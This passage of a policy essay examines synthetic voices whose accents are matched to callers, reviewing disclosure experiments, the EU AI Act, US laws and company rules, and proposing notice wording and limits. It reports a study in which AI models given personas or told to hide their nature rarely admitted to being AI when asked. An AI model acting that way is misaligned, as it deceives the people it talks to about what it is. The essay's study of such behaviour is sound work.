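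The result for the malicious actor resembles Kirk's finding that a bare warning has no effect. But all the participants already knew they were looking for artificial speech, so a warning gave them little new information. Erscoi and Kinnunen acknowledge that this probably weakened all three cues.

The study is also too small to show that a false assurance is harmless. People found about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when the label was absent, but given the margin of error, the true difference could be from roughly −1 to 7 points. A 7-point difference would be a serious loss, because people found only 19% of the synthetic speech overall. The label may also have changed how they worked. They spent about half a minute less on labelled recordings, although they more often placed a marker and then deleted it.

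The label presented the source as trustworthy and didn't mention AI, so the experiment can't show how customers would respond if the bank's agent disclosed that it was an AI. It is more relevant to calls in which a fraudster starts by assuring the customer that the line is secure.

### When the listener has to ask

A caller who hears no announcement can still ask whether she is talking to a machine. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that AI models should always answer that question truthfully. A company can leave out an announcement, even where the law requires one, but would find it harder to remove behavior that the developer had trained into the model. Gausen and most of her co-authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

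The study tested whether models already behave this way. It asked six models about their identity in text, and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in speech as well. The question had 20 wordings, and each was repeated ten times under each of 35 sets of standing instructions, like those a company gives a model before it talks to customers. This made 7,000 cases for each text model. In speech, six synthetic voices asked the questions, which made 42,000 cases for each model.

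| Standing instructions | How often text models said they were AI |
|---|---|
| Act as a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most models, much less often for EVI |
| Play a named person of a given age and sex | Under 50% for most models |
| Play that person and never leave the role | Lower still |
| Play that person and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

Evasive answers counted as failures, so a rate under 50% doesn't mean a model claimed to be human more than half the time. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each test was a single question in English, and a caller might get a different answer later in a conversation.

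GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often when the question was spoken than when it was typed, while EVI's results were mixed. A company that tests only typed questions therefore can't assume that its phone agent will respond the same way to spoken ones.

The second row should worry the bank most, because giving an agent a persona was often enough to stop the model identifying itself as an AI. A bank might add a name and personality as ordinary branding, without intending to deceive anyone. Longer persona descriptions tended to lower the disclosure rate further. Gausen and colleagues also tried instructing the model to disclose whenever asked. This helped in some settings, but when they also instructed the model to hide that it was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero.

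The caller also has to think to ask whether the voice is a machine. Gausen and colleagues accept that their approach can't directly help people who never suspect one. Kirk's Dundonian results suggest that a local accent could increase the number of such people.

Under the proposal, a system must answer identity questions such as "Are you human?" truthfully, because nothing can be both an AI and a human. The proposal treats "Are you a woman?" and "Are you my girlfriend?" as role questions instead. Gausen and colleagues reason that a system can perform a gender or a relationship as part of a character without contradicting the fact that it is an AI, so it needn't disclose anything in reply. It also needn't disclose anything when asked what its childhood was like, although that question assumes a human life.

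They don't discuss regional accents, but "Are you from Barnsley?" looks like a role question under this rule. The agent could answer yes, reminisce about its school and still comply, as long as it admitted to being an AI when the caller asked directly.

The rule makes sense for someone who asked a chatbot to play a character, because she knows what it is and would find constant reminders tiresome. It makes less sense on a bank's phone line, where the caller never agreed to any role-play. If the voice honestly said "I'm an AI", she could infer that its accent was invented, since software has no home town, but not that the bank had matched the accent to hers or why.

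### Why disclosure cut sales but not trust

The largest effect of disclosure comes from a field experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) describes the experiment, in which an AI voice agent phoned customers of a Chinese finance company and asked whether they wanted to renew their loans. Telling customers that the caller was a machine cut renewals by 79.7%, or from 100 to about 20, although the effect depended on whether the agent said so at the start or later.

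Schanke and colleagues did not find this in their own experiment, an investment game with 1,118 people from the United States and Canada. Each player chose whether to join a partner, who could then take some money and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die that gave both of them a five-in-six chance of a payoff. The partner was always an AI, but the researchers told only some players this. Before the player decided, the partner sent no message, a written one, or a spoken one in either a standard male voice or a copy of the player's own voice.

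About 75% joined in whether or not they were told. The groups without disclosure had 660 people and the groups with it had 458, which gives the comparison a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That rules out a drop anywhere near as large as the one on the Chinese sales calls.

Schanke and colleagues suggest that the roughness of their synthetic voices may partly explain the difference. Players may have realised that the partner was a machine without being told, so they would have learned nothing new from the disclosure. The customers in Luo's study may have heard a more convincing voice. They also lived in a different country, and few people in 2019 had much experience of machines that could hold a conversation.

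How easily people can leave probably matters at least as much. Somebody who gets an unexpected sales call can hang up, and learning that the caller is a machine gives them a good reason to. The players had signed up for a paid study and had to make a choice. The people who read the labelled policy messages were also taking part in a study. Disclosure may therefore reduce sales mainly by ending conversations early, with little effect on how people weigh what they hear if they stay.

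If this explanation is right, an announcement should affect the woman in Barnsley fairly little. She rang the bank herself, she needs an answer about her card, and hanging up would mean starting again. She has already decided to stay on the line by the time the agent mentions the savings account.

The measured effect of an AI label also depends on what it is compared with. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, particularly a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI than when it named an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Part of each difference may arise because the expert's or agency's name improved people's ratings. To isolate the effect of the AI label, an experiment also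 needs a group that sees no label, as Gallegos and colleagues had.

Companies may be able to offset any negative effects of disclosure. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan ran a field experiment in which voice chatbots phoned drivers for a transport platform. Making the chatbots sound more human, with features including interjections and filler words, improved the results even when the chatbots disclosed what they were. Drivers were also more willing to share information with the humanised chatbots, which the researchers interpret as a sign of trust.

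They didn't test accents, but a company that has to disclose that its voice is AI could try a local accent for the same purpose. A disclosure rule might then lead to voices with stronger group markers.

### Telling people that a voice was matched to them

No experiment appears to have tested whether listeners trust or follow a synthetic voice less after being told that it was matched to their accent. All the disclosures above concern whether the speaker or author is an AI, or what AI can do.

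Schanke and colleagues came closest, because some of their players heard a voice modelled on their own. The researchers made the copies from the consent statement that each player had read aloud over the phone. Among players who heard a copy of their own voice and knew that the partner was an AI, 89.5% joined the game, the highest share in any group. That was reliably more than among those who heard the standard voice or received no message. Knowing that the partner was a machine evidently didn't eliminate the effect. But the researchers don't describe telling any players that the voice was a copy of their own, which players would need to know in order to discount it.

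The standard voice in this comparison was always male, while nearly half the players were women, so the copied voices may have done better partly because they matched the player's sex. A follow-up experiment found more trust in voices acoustically closer to the player's own, but one of the four measures of closeness was pitch, which also differs between men and women. The copied voices were no more effective than the written message from an undisclosed partner.

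The later journal version, *Digital Lyrebirds*, likewise found that people trusted an agent more when it used a copy of their voice. According to Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, this didn't depend on whether participants knew they were dealing with a bot. All of this evidence concerns likeness to an individual's voice rather than a group's. Schanke and colleagues recruited only in North America, partly to keep accent differences out of the experiment.

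Research on tailored text suggests that matching can still make a message more persuasive after a disclosure. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which warnings had no significant effect on the persuasiveness of political messages tailored to readers' individual characteristics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes AI-written messages, tailored to the reader's personality, that stayed about as persuasive when readers learned that an AI wrote them. However, those readers might have been more bothered to learn that somebody had studied their personality to write the message.

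Disclosing a marker might have more effect than an AI label because it prompts the listener to think about the company's motive. A company that copies her accent presumably wants something from her. Pointing out a matched accent might provoke the dislike that some people in Basoah and colleagues' experiment felt for a chatbot that imitated their own variety of English. It might also amuse people, or increase their trust by making the company seem candid.

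Adding a group of players who are told that the voice is a copy of their own to Schanke and colleagues' game could test whether telling listeners changes their response. With 115 people per group, roughly the number in the original experiment, it could reliably detect a fall from 89.5% to about 75%. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 860 people per group, by the formula given earlier. A version with accents would probably need more people, because a shared accent seems to affect listeners less reliably than a copy of their own voice.

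## What current laws and company rules cover

A company that matches a synthetic voice to its callers might have to tell them that the voice is artificial, that the group identity it suggests is invented, or that the company matched it to them. The EU and several American states require companies to disclose that a voice is artificial, at least in some settings. None of the rules below requires them to disclose that the voice's accent is invented. The EU goes furthest on matching, because a company there may have to tell callers that software is sorting them by voice.

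The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It wouldn't normally cover a British bank's customer in Barnsley, so suppose instead that a woman in Cork rings an Irish bank. Software uses her first sentence to work out where she comes from, and the bank's AI agent answers in a Cork accent.

### Announcing an AI voice in the EU

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people who talk to it know it is AI. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) recommends a spoken statement at the start of a phone call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant" alone or a line in the terms and conditions.

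One announcement is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. If recommending a savings account counts as financial advice, the woman in Cork should probably hear a reminder.

A provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission wants there to be "almost no doubt" and treats a human-sounding voice as a reason for doubt. It also rules out the exception for systems open to the general public, including children and elderly people, who might not realise they are dealing with an AI. A bank's phone line would have difficulty qualifying, and Kirk's Scottish results suggest that a local accent would make the AI even less obvious.

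The system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature, or when the conversation suggests they are confused about it. This is stricter than the proposal by Gausen and colleagues, which would let an agent answer questions about its childhood in character. If a caller asks the agent where in Cork it went to school, she may think it is human, so under the guidelines it should tell her that it's an AI. The guidelines don't require it to explain why it has a Cork accent.

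An AI agent has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, in this case the bank, but that duty doesn't cover the identity its accent suggests. The guidelines also say that providers should avoid any risk of deception or manipulation throughout the interaction. A lawyer could use that against an agent that says it is an AI and then talks about growing up in Cork, but it would be harder to use against one that only has the accent.

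The duty also falls on the provider, but the bank may choose the accent. A provider that builds in an adequate AI announcement may not know that the bank is matching voices to callers.

### When a human uses accent conversion

The announcement rule doesn't apply when software changes a human agent's accent. The Commission excludes customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate, because the customer is still talking to a person. Two other parts of Article 50 might apply.

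The first rule requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio to put a machine-readable mark in it, such as a watermark, and to make a means of detecting the mark available. Standard editing is exempt. The Commission says this includes noise reduction, but not changes that materially affect the "meaning, style or intent" of the content. Its examples of changes that need a mark include altering a person's skin colour in an image. Babel and Cardoso compared accent conversion to glasses that change how people's skin colour appears, and by that analogy, converted speech would need a mark.

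A customer wouldn't hear the mark, though it could help an investigator who has a recording of the call. The Commission may also exempt live audio that nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know that AI has generated or altered what they hear. The guidelines exempt customised synthetic voices that people with disabilities use to communicate, because they treat these voices as assistive technology. Weinberg's Argentine voice would probably qualify.

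The other rule that could apply is the one on deep fakes, which requires the company using the software to tell people, in a way they can perceive, that AI has generated or manipulated the content. The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include a person who could plausibly exist.

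Under the guidelines, for example, a radio broadcast is not a deep fake if AI adjusts the volume or removes noise without altering the speakers' words "or their way of speaking". This implies that accent conversion, which does alter someone's way of speaking, could create a deep fake. But the guidelines also exclude insignificant changes, including some that improve accessibility, and a call centre would no doubt argue that it was only making its staff easier to understand. If the rule does apply, the customer would learn that AI had manipulated the audio, but not necessarily that it had changed the agent's accent.

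Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, to show that they comply with the rules on marking and on labelling deep fakes, but not with those on spoken AI announcements in phone calls or notices about sorting callers. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code and the guidelines complete the Commission's guidance on Article 50. More specific advice about accents therefore seems unlikely soon.

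### Sorting callers by their speech

To match the woman in Cork from her first sentence, the bank has to put her in a category. Under the Act, software that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data is a biometric categorisation system. Companies that use such a system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating.

Under the EU AI Act, biometric data can include behavioural characteristics. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that this definition is broader than the one in EU data protection law. Speech analysed by software very probably falls within the Act's definition, since the Commission gives inferring race from a voice as an example of biometric categorisation.

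An exception covers categorisation that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. If the bank's speech recognition works properly only after other software has identified the caller's accent, the bank could reasonably argue that this step is necessary. It could not reasonably argue that choosing a Cork voice for the reply is necessary, because the agent can give the caller the same information in any accent.

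The bank would then have to notify her by the time the system first analyses her speech. But according to the guidelines, the Act doesn't require the notice to give reasons. She might hear that "this service uses software to categorise callers by voice" and never connect it with the friendly Cork accent that follows. Data protection law requires the bank to disclose its purposes, but the bank could do so in a privacy policy that few callers read.

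The bank can avoid the notice by choosing the voice based on her address or phone number instead of her speech, since neither is biometric data. She would hear the same voice. A bank that used one Cork voice for everyone who called its Cork branch wouldn't be sorting callers.

Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans companies from categorising individuals by using biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include region or class. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a system that "claims to be capable" of inferring race from voice as an example of what is banned, so a vendor couldn't defend such a product by pointing out that it is often wrong.

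Ethnicity is a harder case because the ban mentions only race, while data protection law covers both racial and ethnic origin. Suppose a Dutch company's software detects a Moroccan-Dutch accent and picks a voice to match. If a court treats that as inferring race, the practice is banned. Otherwise, the system would probably count as high-risk, a class that the Commission says includes biometric categorisation by other characteristics that data protection law treats as sensitive. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that inferences about such characteristics may be sensitive data, which a company can process only under an exception such as explicit consent.

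A regional label can also conceal an ethnic one. Software might sort French callers into "central Paris" and "northern suburbs", with the second category in practice a proxy for North African descent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law is uncertain for systems designed to achieve a similar result without explicitly inferring a sensitive trait.

Speech-to-speech models add to the uncertainty because they could match an accent without producing a label such as "Cork". The Act's definition depends on the purpose of assigning people to categories, so a model that matched callers' accents by accident would probably fall outside it. A developer who instructed the model to match each caller's accent would have a weaker argument that the definition does not apply.

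| How the company picks the accent | Notice that software categorises callers | Ban on inferring race |
|---|---|---|
| The caller chooses it | No | No |
| From the caller's address or phone number | No | No |
| Software infers the caller's region from speech | Probably | No, unless region is a proxy for race |
| Software infers the caller's ethnicity from speech | Probably, if not banned | Unclear |
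| Software infers the caller's race from speech | Not relevant, because the practice is banned | Yes |
| A speech-to-speech model is told to match the caller | Unclear | Unclear |

### Manipulation and consumer law

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

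The bank's matched accent might well count as a manipulative technique. The Commission says such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities, and mentions messages tailored to an individual's personal data. It also includes influence that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so announcing the match wouldn't automatically make it lawful. This view is closer to Klenk's than to that of Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation has to be hidden.

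The other conditions are much harder to meet. A savings account with a fair rate doesn't cause significant harm. A regulator would also struggle to show that the accent had appreciably impaired anyone's judgement, because the experiments on shared accents found modest effects at best. A fraudulent investment sold in the same voice is more likely to meet the conditions. One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam.

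A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Coming from Cork isn't such a vulnerability, but a lender that used familiar accents to press unaffordable loans on confused elderly customers would be exploiting one. A court might still be more concerned with the lender's other conduct than with the accent.

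A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Article 50, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For smaller businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

Complaints about accents may be more realistic under ordinary consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. The Commission explains that a practice only has to be likely to affect the average consumer's decision, and that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. A complainant would still have to show that the accent misled people or unfairly influenced them. The bank could reply that it described the account correctly and that nobody chooses a savings account because of an accent. This would be less convincing if the bank had bought the voice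 from a vendor who promised, as Bijani does, that a regional accent would raise customers' trust.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They didn't delay the requirements for the spoken AI announcement, the notice about categorising callers or the labelling of deep fakes, all of which have applied since 2 August. Providers whose generative systems were on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output.

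The longer delay applies to high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the duties for the group that includes biometric categorisation moved back 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments also added two bans that take effect on 2 December 2026, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, shows that they cover intimate images made without consent and material depicting child sexual abuse.

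The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the wording of the Article 50 guidelines on 20 July but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

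### The United States and Canada

American federal law has focused on whether people agreed to receive a call. In February 2024, after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Companies therefore generally need consent before they use an AI voice to call people. They must identify the business that is calling, but the ruling doesn't require them to disclose that the voice is AI. It also doesn't cover calls that customers make, such as to their bank, because the statute restricts calls that companies make.

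In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use AI voices to say so at the start of the call, but a year later it had not adopted the proposal. The FCC's existing ruling also carries less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal district courts do not have to follow the agency's reading of the statute.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its "artificial identity" in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company avoids liability by disclosing that the bot is a bot, even if it gives the bot an invented Texan persona. The law probably doesn't cover ordinary phone calls, because it defines "online" in terms of websites and applications.

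A later California law, in force since January 2025, covers automated calls that play recorded messages. A person has to introduce the message live and tell the listener if it uses an artificial voice, which the law defines as one that AI has generated or "significantly altered". A recorded voice might meet that definition if software had changed its accent, but a live conversation with a call-centre agent wouldn't involve a recorded message.

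Newer laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, require more regular disclosure. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Both laws exclude ordinary customer service bots.

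Laws in Maine and Utah come closer to covering the bank's phone line. Since September 2025, Maine has required businesses to tell consumers clearly that they aren't dealing with a human if a chatbot might otherwise mislead them. The law covers chatbots that hold spoken conversations. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, so a caller who doesn't think to ask could complete an ordinary purchase without learning that the voice is AI.

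In Canada, the dispute over accent conversion at Telus Digital has drawn attention but little regulation. The OECD's *AI Accent Masking in Canadian Call Centres Sparks Transparency and Labor Concerns*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes possible deception of customers but reports no direct breach of the law and no action by a regulator. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. The Competition Act does prohibit materially misleading representations that promote a product or business. Applying it to accent conversion would require arguing that a North American accent amounts to a representation that the agent is in North America.

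### Company rules on accents

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, said that models should be willing to speak in any accent, but without exaggeration or stereotypes. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, the model should use a realistic accent and not mention tortilla factories.

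Under the same rule, models must not change their accent mid-conversation unless explicitly asked. OpenAI gives the example of a model that wrongly switches to a Nepalese accent when a user asks about Mount Everest. An agent that gradually took on a caller's Cork accent would also break this rule.

But the rule is a default that developers can explicitly override. The bank could instruct the model to match each caller's accent, subject to OpenAI's other rules. It could also choose a Cork voice before the agent first spoke, so the accent would never change and the default wouldn't apply. The rule protects users from an unexpected change of accent but gives them no information about why the voice had its original accent.

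Another example in the same document is closer to the problem of matching. A user who appears on video in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes, and the model should ask about preferences instead of guessing them from the clothes. OpenAI calls the guess "presumptuous and potentially offensive". Guessing from a user's vowels which accent they would like to hear seems no less presumptuous, although OpenAI doesn't make that comparison.

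The document also discourages unnecessary reminders that the model is an AI, because users may find them condescending. That is reasonable in a chat window where users already know they are talking to an AI. On a European bank's phone line, a developer would have to override this guidance whenever the Commission's guidelines call for reminders.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values, including honesty and human agency, and retired much of its detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The accent rule was part of that guidance, so it may no longer apply. Honesty and human agency could support a similar rule, but a model might also treat matching a caller's accent as considerate.

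OpenAI's developer guide to text-to-speech has required customers to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated. Microsoft has required similar disclosure from customers who build custom voices. The accent advice from Amazon and Google described earlier is instead meant to steer developers away from accent instructions that may work badly. Developers can follow it by using a regional voice from Google's library, even if callers don't know why they are hearing that voice.

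| Rule | Must listeners learn that the voice is artificial? | That its group identity is invented? | That it was matched to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI agent | Yes, unless obvious | No | Partly: they may have to learn that software categorises them by voice, but not why |
| EU AI Act, human agent with accent conversion | Perhaps, as manipulated audio | No | No |
| FCC ruling of 2024 | No, but AI calls generally need consent | No | No |
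| California bot law | In effect, for online bots used to mislead people into a purchase or vote | No | No |
| California law on automated calls | Yes, for recorded messages | No | No |
| New York and California companion chatbot laws | Yes, though in California only if users could be misled | No | No |
| Maine chatbot law | Yes, if consumers could be misled | No | No |
| Utah AI law | Generally only if they ask | No | No |
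| OpenAI's 2025 accent rule | No | No | No, but models shouldn't change accent unasked by default |
| OpenAI's text-to-speech guide | Yes | No | No |

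## What adequate disclosure and limits would contain

Under current rules, a bank can match its agent's accent to a caller's without explaining why during the call. A proper explanation would correct what the caller is likely to assume. The woman in Barnsley may think that she is talking to a person who grew up near her and that they share an accent by coincidence. The bank would have to tell her that the voice is artificial, that its apparent background is invented, and that the bank matched the accent to hers. It would also have to say what data it used to do this and why it did so.

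Companies would probably most like to leave out of a disclosure what data they used to choose the voice's accent and why they chose it, but both affect how a customer should respond. If a bank analysed her speech to pick the accent, she may object to the analysis itself. She also has more reason to resist an accent meant to sell her something than one meant to help her follow the conversation.

### Wording for a spoken notice

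A version for the Barnsley call could run:

> This is an AI. Its Yorkshire accent is artificial. The bank matched it to your address to help sell accounts. To hear another voice, say "change voice".

That is 27 words, which take about 11 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. A bank that takes a million such calls a year would use about 3,000 hours of its customers' time. "Artificial" is a better word than "fake", which might sound like an insult to the accent.

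The third sentence may be useful mainly because banks would dislike broadcasting it. A bank that finds it embarrassing can stop matching accents and go back to saying only "This is an AI."

A bank that gives its synthetic voice an accent might tell customers only, "We use voice technology to improve your experience." The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject similar vagueness in AI announcements. "Services on this website use AI" is too general, and "this system uses LLMs" names a technology without explaining what it means for the user. A disclosure about a group marker should meet the same standard, and the purpose it states should match the company's own documents. If the bank's marketing team compared sales with and without the accent, the notice should include sales as a purpose.

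The wording depends on how the company picked the voice:

| How the company picked the voice | What callers would hear |
|---|---|
| The caller chose it | "This is an AI." |
| One regional voice for everybody, picked for its appeal | "This is an AI. The bank picked its Yorkshire accent because it thinks customers trust it." |
| Matched to the caller's speech | "This is an AI. Its Yorkshire accent is artificial. The bank matched it to the way you speak to help sell accounts." |
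| A human agent with accent conversion | "You're speaking to a person. Software is changing their accent." |

The last notice could expose call-centre staff to the abuse that the software is supposed to prevent. A company could instead play every caller the same message before any agent picks up, such as "Software changes some of our agents' accents." Callers wouldn't know whether this applied to their own call, which makes the message less informative but also keeps that information from hostile callers.

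A duty to explain group markers should depend on what the company did. Every voice suggests some group, as Székely and colleagues argue, so a duty that covered every marker would never end. The duty should apply if the company picked an accent for its effect on callers or matched it to them, but not if the accent merely came with the training data.

Notices that explain why a synthetic voice has a particular accent have to cover standard accents too. If a bank picked a southern English voice because it sounds professional, it should tell callers so. If it explained only its Yorkshire voices, callers might conclude that only the Yorkshire accent is a trick, which would harm people in Barnsley who answer phones for a living. A bank could test for this by counting how often callers ask its human staff whether they are robots, and checking whether staff with regional accents are asked more often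 after the notices begin.

The duty also has to fall on the company that picked the voice, because the developer may not know how or why the company chose it.

### When to give the notice

The caller hears the accent from the agent's first word, so a notice in the agent's own voice comes too late to prevent a first impression. The bank could have a different voice read the notice before the agent starts, much as phone lines already play a message about call recording.

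She may also have forgotten the disclosure by the time it matters. The European Commission suggests reminders when an AI system's role changes during an interaction. In the Barnsley call, the role changes when the agent finishes the card payment and brings up the savings account. The reminder, "The bank matched this AI's accent to your address," would come just before the offer and take under four seconds to say.

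Repeating the notice at fixed intervals would work less well. BCLP's *The AI Office has published its first Code of Practice on transparency* summarises an early draft of the EU's voluntary code, which called for one notice in deepfake audio shorter than 30 seconds and repeated notices in anything longer. Repeated notices suit a podcast, because people may start listening halfway through. On a phone call, a timed reminder could interrupt someone reading out her card number and still not play when the sales offer is made.

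People would also learn to ignore reminders if there were too many. Gausen and colleagues note that on-screen labels lose their effect as users get used to them, and most callers have probably stopped listening to "calls may be recorded". It would be better to give the notice at the start of the call, before an offer, and when a new person joins or the caller returns from a human agent.

Callers can't look back at a spoken notice as they could at a label on a screen, so the bank should repeat it on request and offer to send it as a text message. The notice should also be spoken slowly enough to follow, unlike the terms and conditions at the end of a radio advertisement. *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, requires spoken labels at a normal speaking rate, which it puts at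 roughly 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute.

### Answers on request and records for auditors

A caller who wants to know more might ask "Are you from round here?" or "Why do you sound like me?" Under Gausen and colleagues' proposal, the agent could answer such questions in character. On a service call, they should count as questions about identity, and the answer could be:

> No, this is an AI, so it doesn't come from anywhere. The bank gave it a Yorkshire accent because your address is in Barnsley, and didn't analyse your speech to choose it. The bank matches accents on calls offering savings accounts because it hopes more people will say yes. The accent is no guide to whether this account suits you. You can change the voice without changing the offer.

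This takes about 30 seconds. The bank would have to write it in advance, because a language model that handles only text may have no information about the voice that reads its replies aloud. If asked about its accent, the model might well say it has none.

Of the methods Gausen and colleagues suggest for disclosing AI status, an output filter fits this job best. This separate program recognises questions about identity and makes sure the caller gets the approved answer. A company can update it without retraining the model, but it can fail on unfamiliar wording, so the bank would need to test it with the many ways people in Barnsley might ask. Gausen and colleagues also considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always trigger disclosure, but decided against it, partly because it would protect only people who knew the phrase. For the same reason, "change voice" shouldn't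 be the only request that works.

The caller can't check any of these answers herself. An auditor could, if the bank kept a record like this:

| Item | Entry for the Barnsley call |
|---|---|
| Voice | Name and version of the synthetic voice, and its accent label |
| Decision | Marketing team, with the date |
| Rule | Yorkshire voice for South Yorkshire addresses |
| Data used | Customer's address |
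| Purpose | To sell more savings accounts |
| Tests | Sales with matched and unmatched voices |
| Notices | Exact wording, and when the caller heard it |
| Changes | Any change of voice during the call, and who asked for it |

Companies' own tests of these voices may be the most valuable item to disclose. Researchers have little evidence on whether matching a voice's accent to the customer's changes what people buy, but a bank with millions of calls could find out in a week. A regulator that could see the results would know whether there was a real problem.

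These records also create a risk if the bank chose synthetic voices to match customers' speech, because they would show how software had classified each customer's accent and sometimes, in effect, their ethnicity. The bank should keep the rule it used to choose voices for as long as auditors need it, but delete the individual classifications much sooner.

### Limits on choosing and matching voices

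Disclosure doesn't remove the accent, which may still have some influence on listeners. Limits apply to the voice itself. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Limit | What it blocks | Who could enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the voice | A company's choice of accent for its effect on callers | Consumer regulators, by making test calls | Time on the call |
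| One accent throughout a conversation | Drift or deliberate matching during the call | Developers, through default settings, and auditors | Small, if callers can still ask for a change |
| No matching on inferred traits without consent | Software that guesses a caller's background from speech, name or address and picks a voice to suit | Data protection authorities | Another question for the caller |
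| No matching in sales, debt collection, political or medical calls | Matching where misplaced trust could do most harm | Financial, election and health regulators | Some people lose a voice they follow more easily |
| An audible sign in all synthetic speech | The belief that the speaker is human | Large voice providers and telecoms regulators | Less pleasant and sometimes less clear speech |

Letting users choose a voice is only a partial solution, because many callers with a blocked card will take whatever voice they get. The default therefore matters more than the other options, and a bank whose default is already matched to the caller gives up very little by offering them. A company could also offer only voices that help it sell. The forum post *What should the norms around AI voices be?* points out that AI companies could test slight variations of a voice to find the one that keeps users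 most engaged. It also mentions the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that companies may offer highly compelling voices if users want them. But a user who picks the most charming voice may want pleasant company without wanting to become easier to persuade.

Requiring an agent to keep one accent throughout a call has few drawbacks and prevents the strangest cases, such as an agent that sounds more like the caller with every sentence. The rule should cover accent but not speed or loudness, because an agent ought to slow down for somebody who is struggling to follow. It would not stop a bank from choosing a voice to match the caller's before the call begins.

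The consent rule covers that gap, provided that it applies to addresses and names as well as speech. Speech-recognition software should still be able to identify a Yorkshire accent to understand the caller, but the company couldn't use the result to pick a voice without the caller's consent. People who want to get on with their call often agree to whatever they are asked, so the default should be an unmatched voice, and refusing should carry no penalty.

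Banning companies from matching a synthetic voice to the listener's group in particular kinds of call avoids relying on consent. Debtors can't easily switch to another collector, and a patient who follows bad advice may not be able to correct the mistake. Enforcement is hardest in political campaigns, which may be over before a regulator can act. A patient who asks for a familiar voice should still get one, since the ban would apply to the company's choice of voice and not the user's.

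Sales calls are the hardest to define. The woman in Barnsley rang about her card, and her call became a sales call only halfway through. If the ban applied from that point, the agent would have to drop its Yorkshire accent mid-call, which would break the rule about keeping one accent and probably alarm her. So the bank would have to choose before the call between a matched voice that never sells anything and an unmatched one that may.

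The experiments don't prove enough harm to make such a ban urgent. But the ban would cost the bank much only if a matched accent had a large effect on sales, and in that case customers would need the ban. The exception is matching that makes speech easier to understand, which a company could show with a comprehension test. This exception is a good reason to limit the ban to a few kinds of call.

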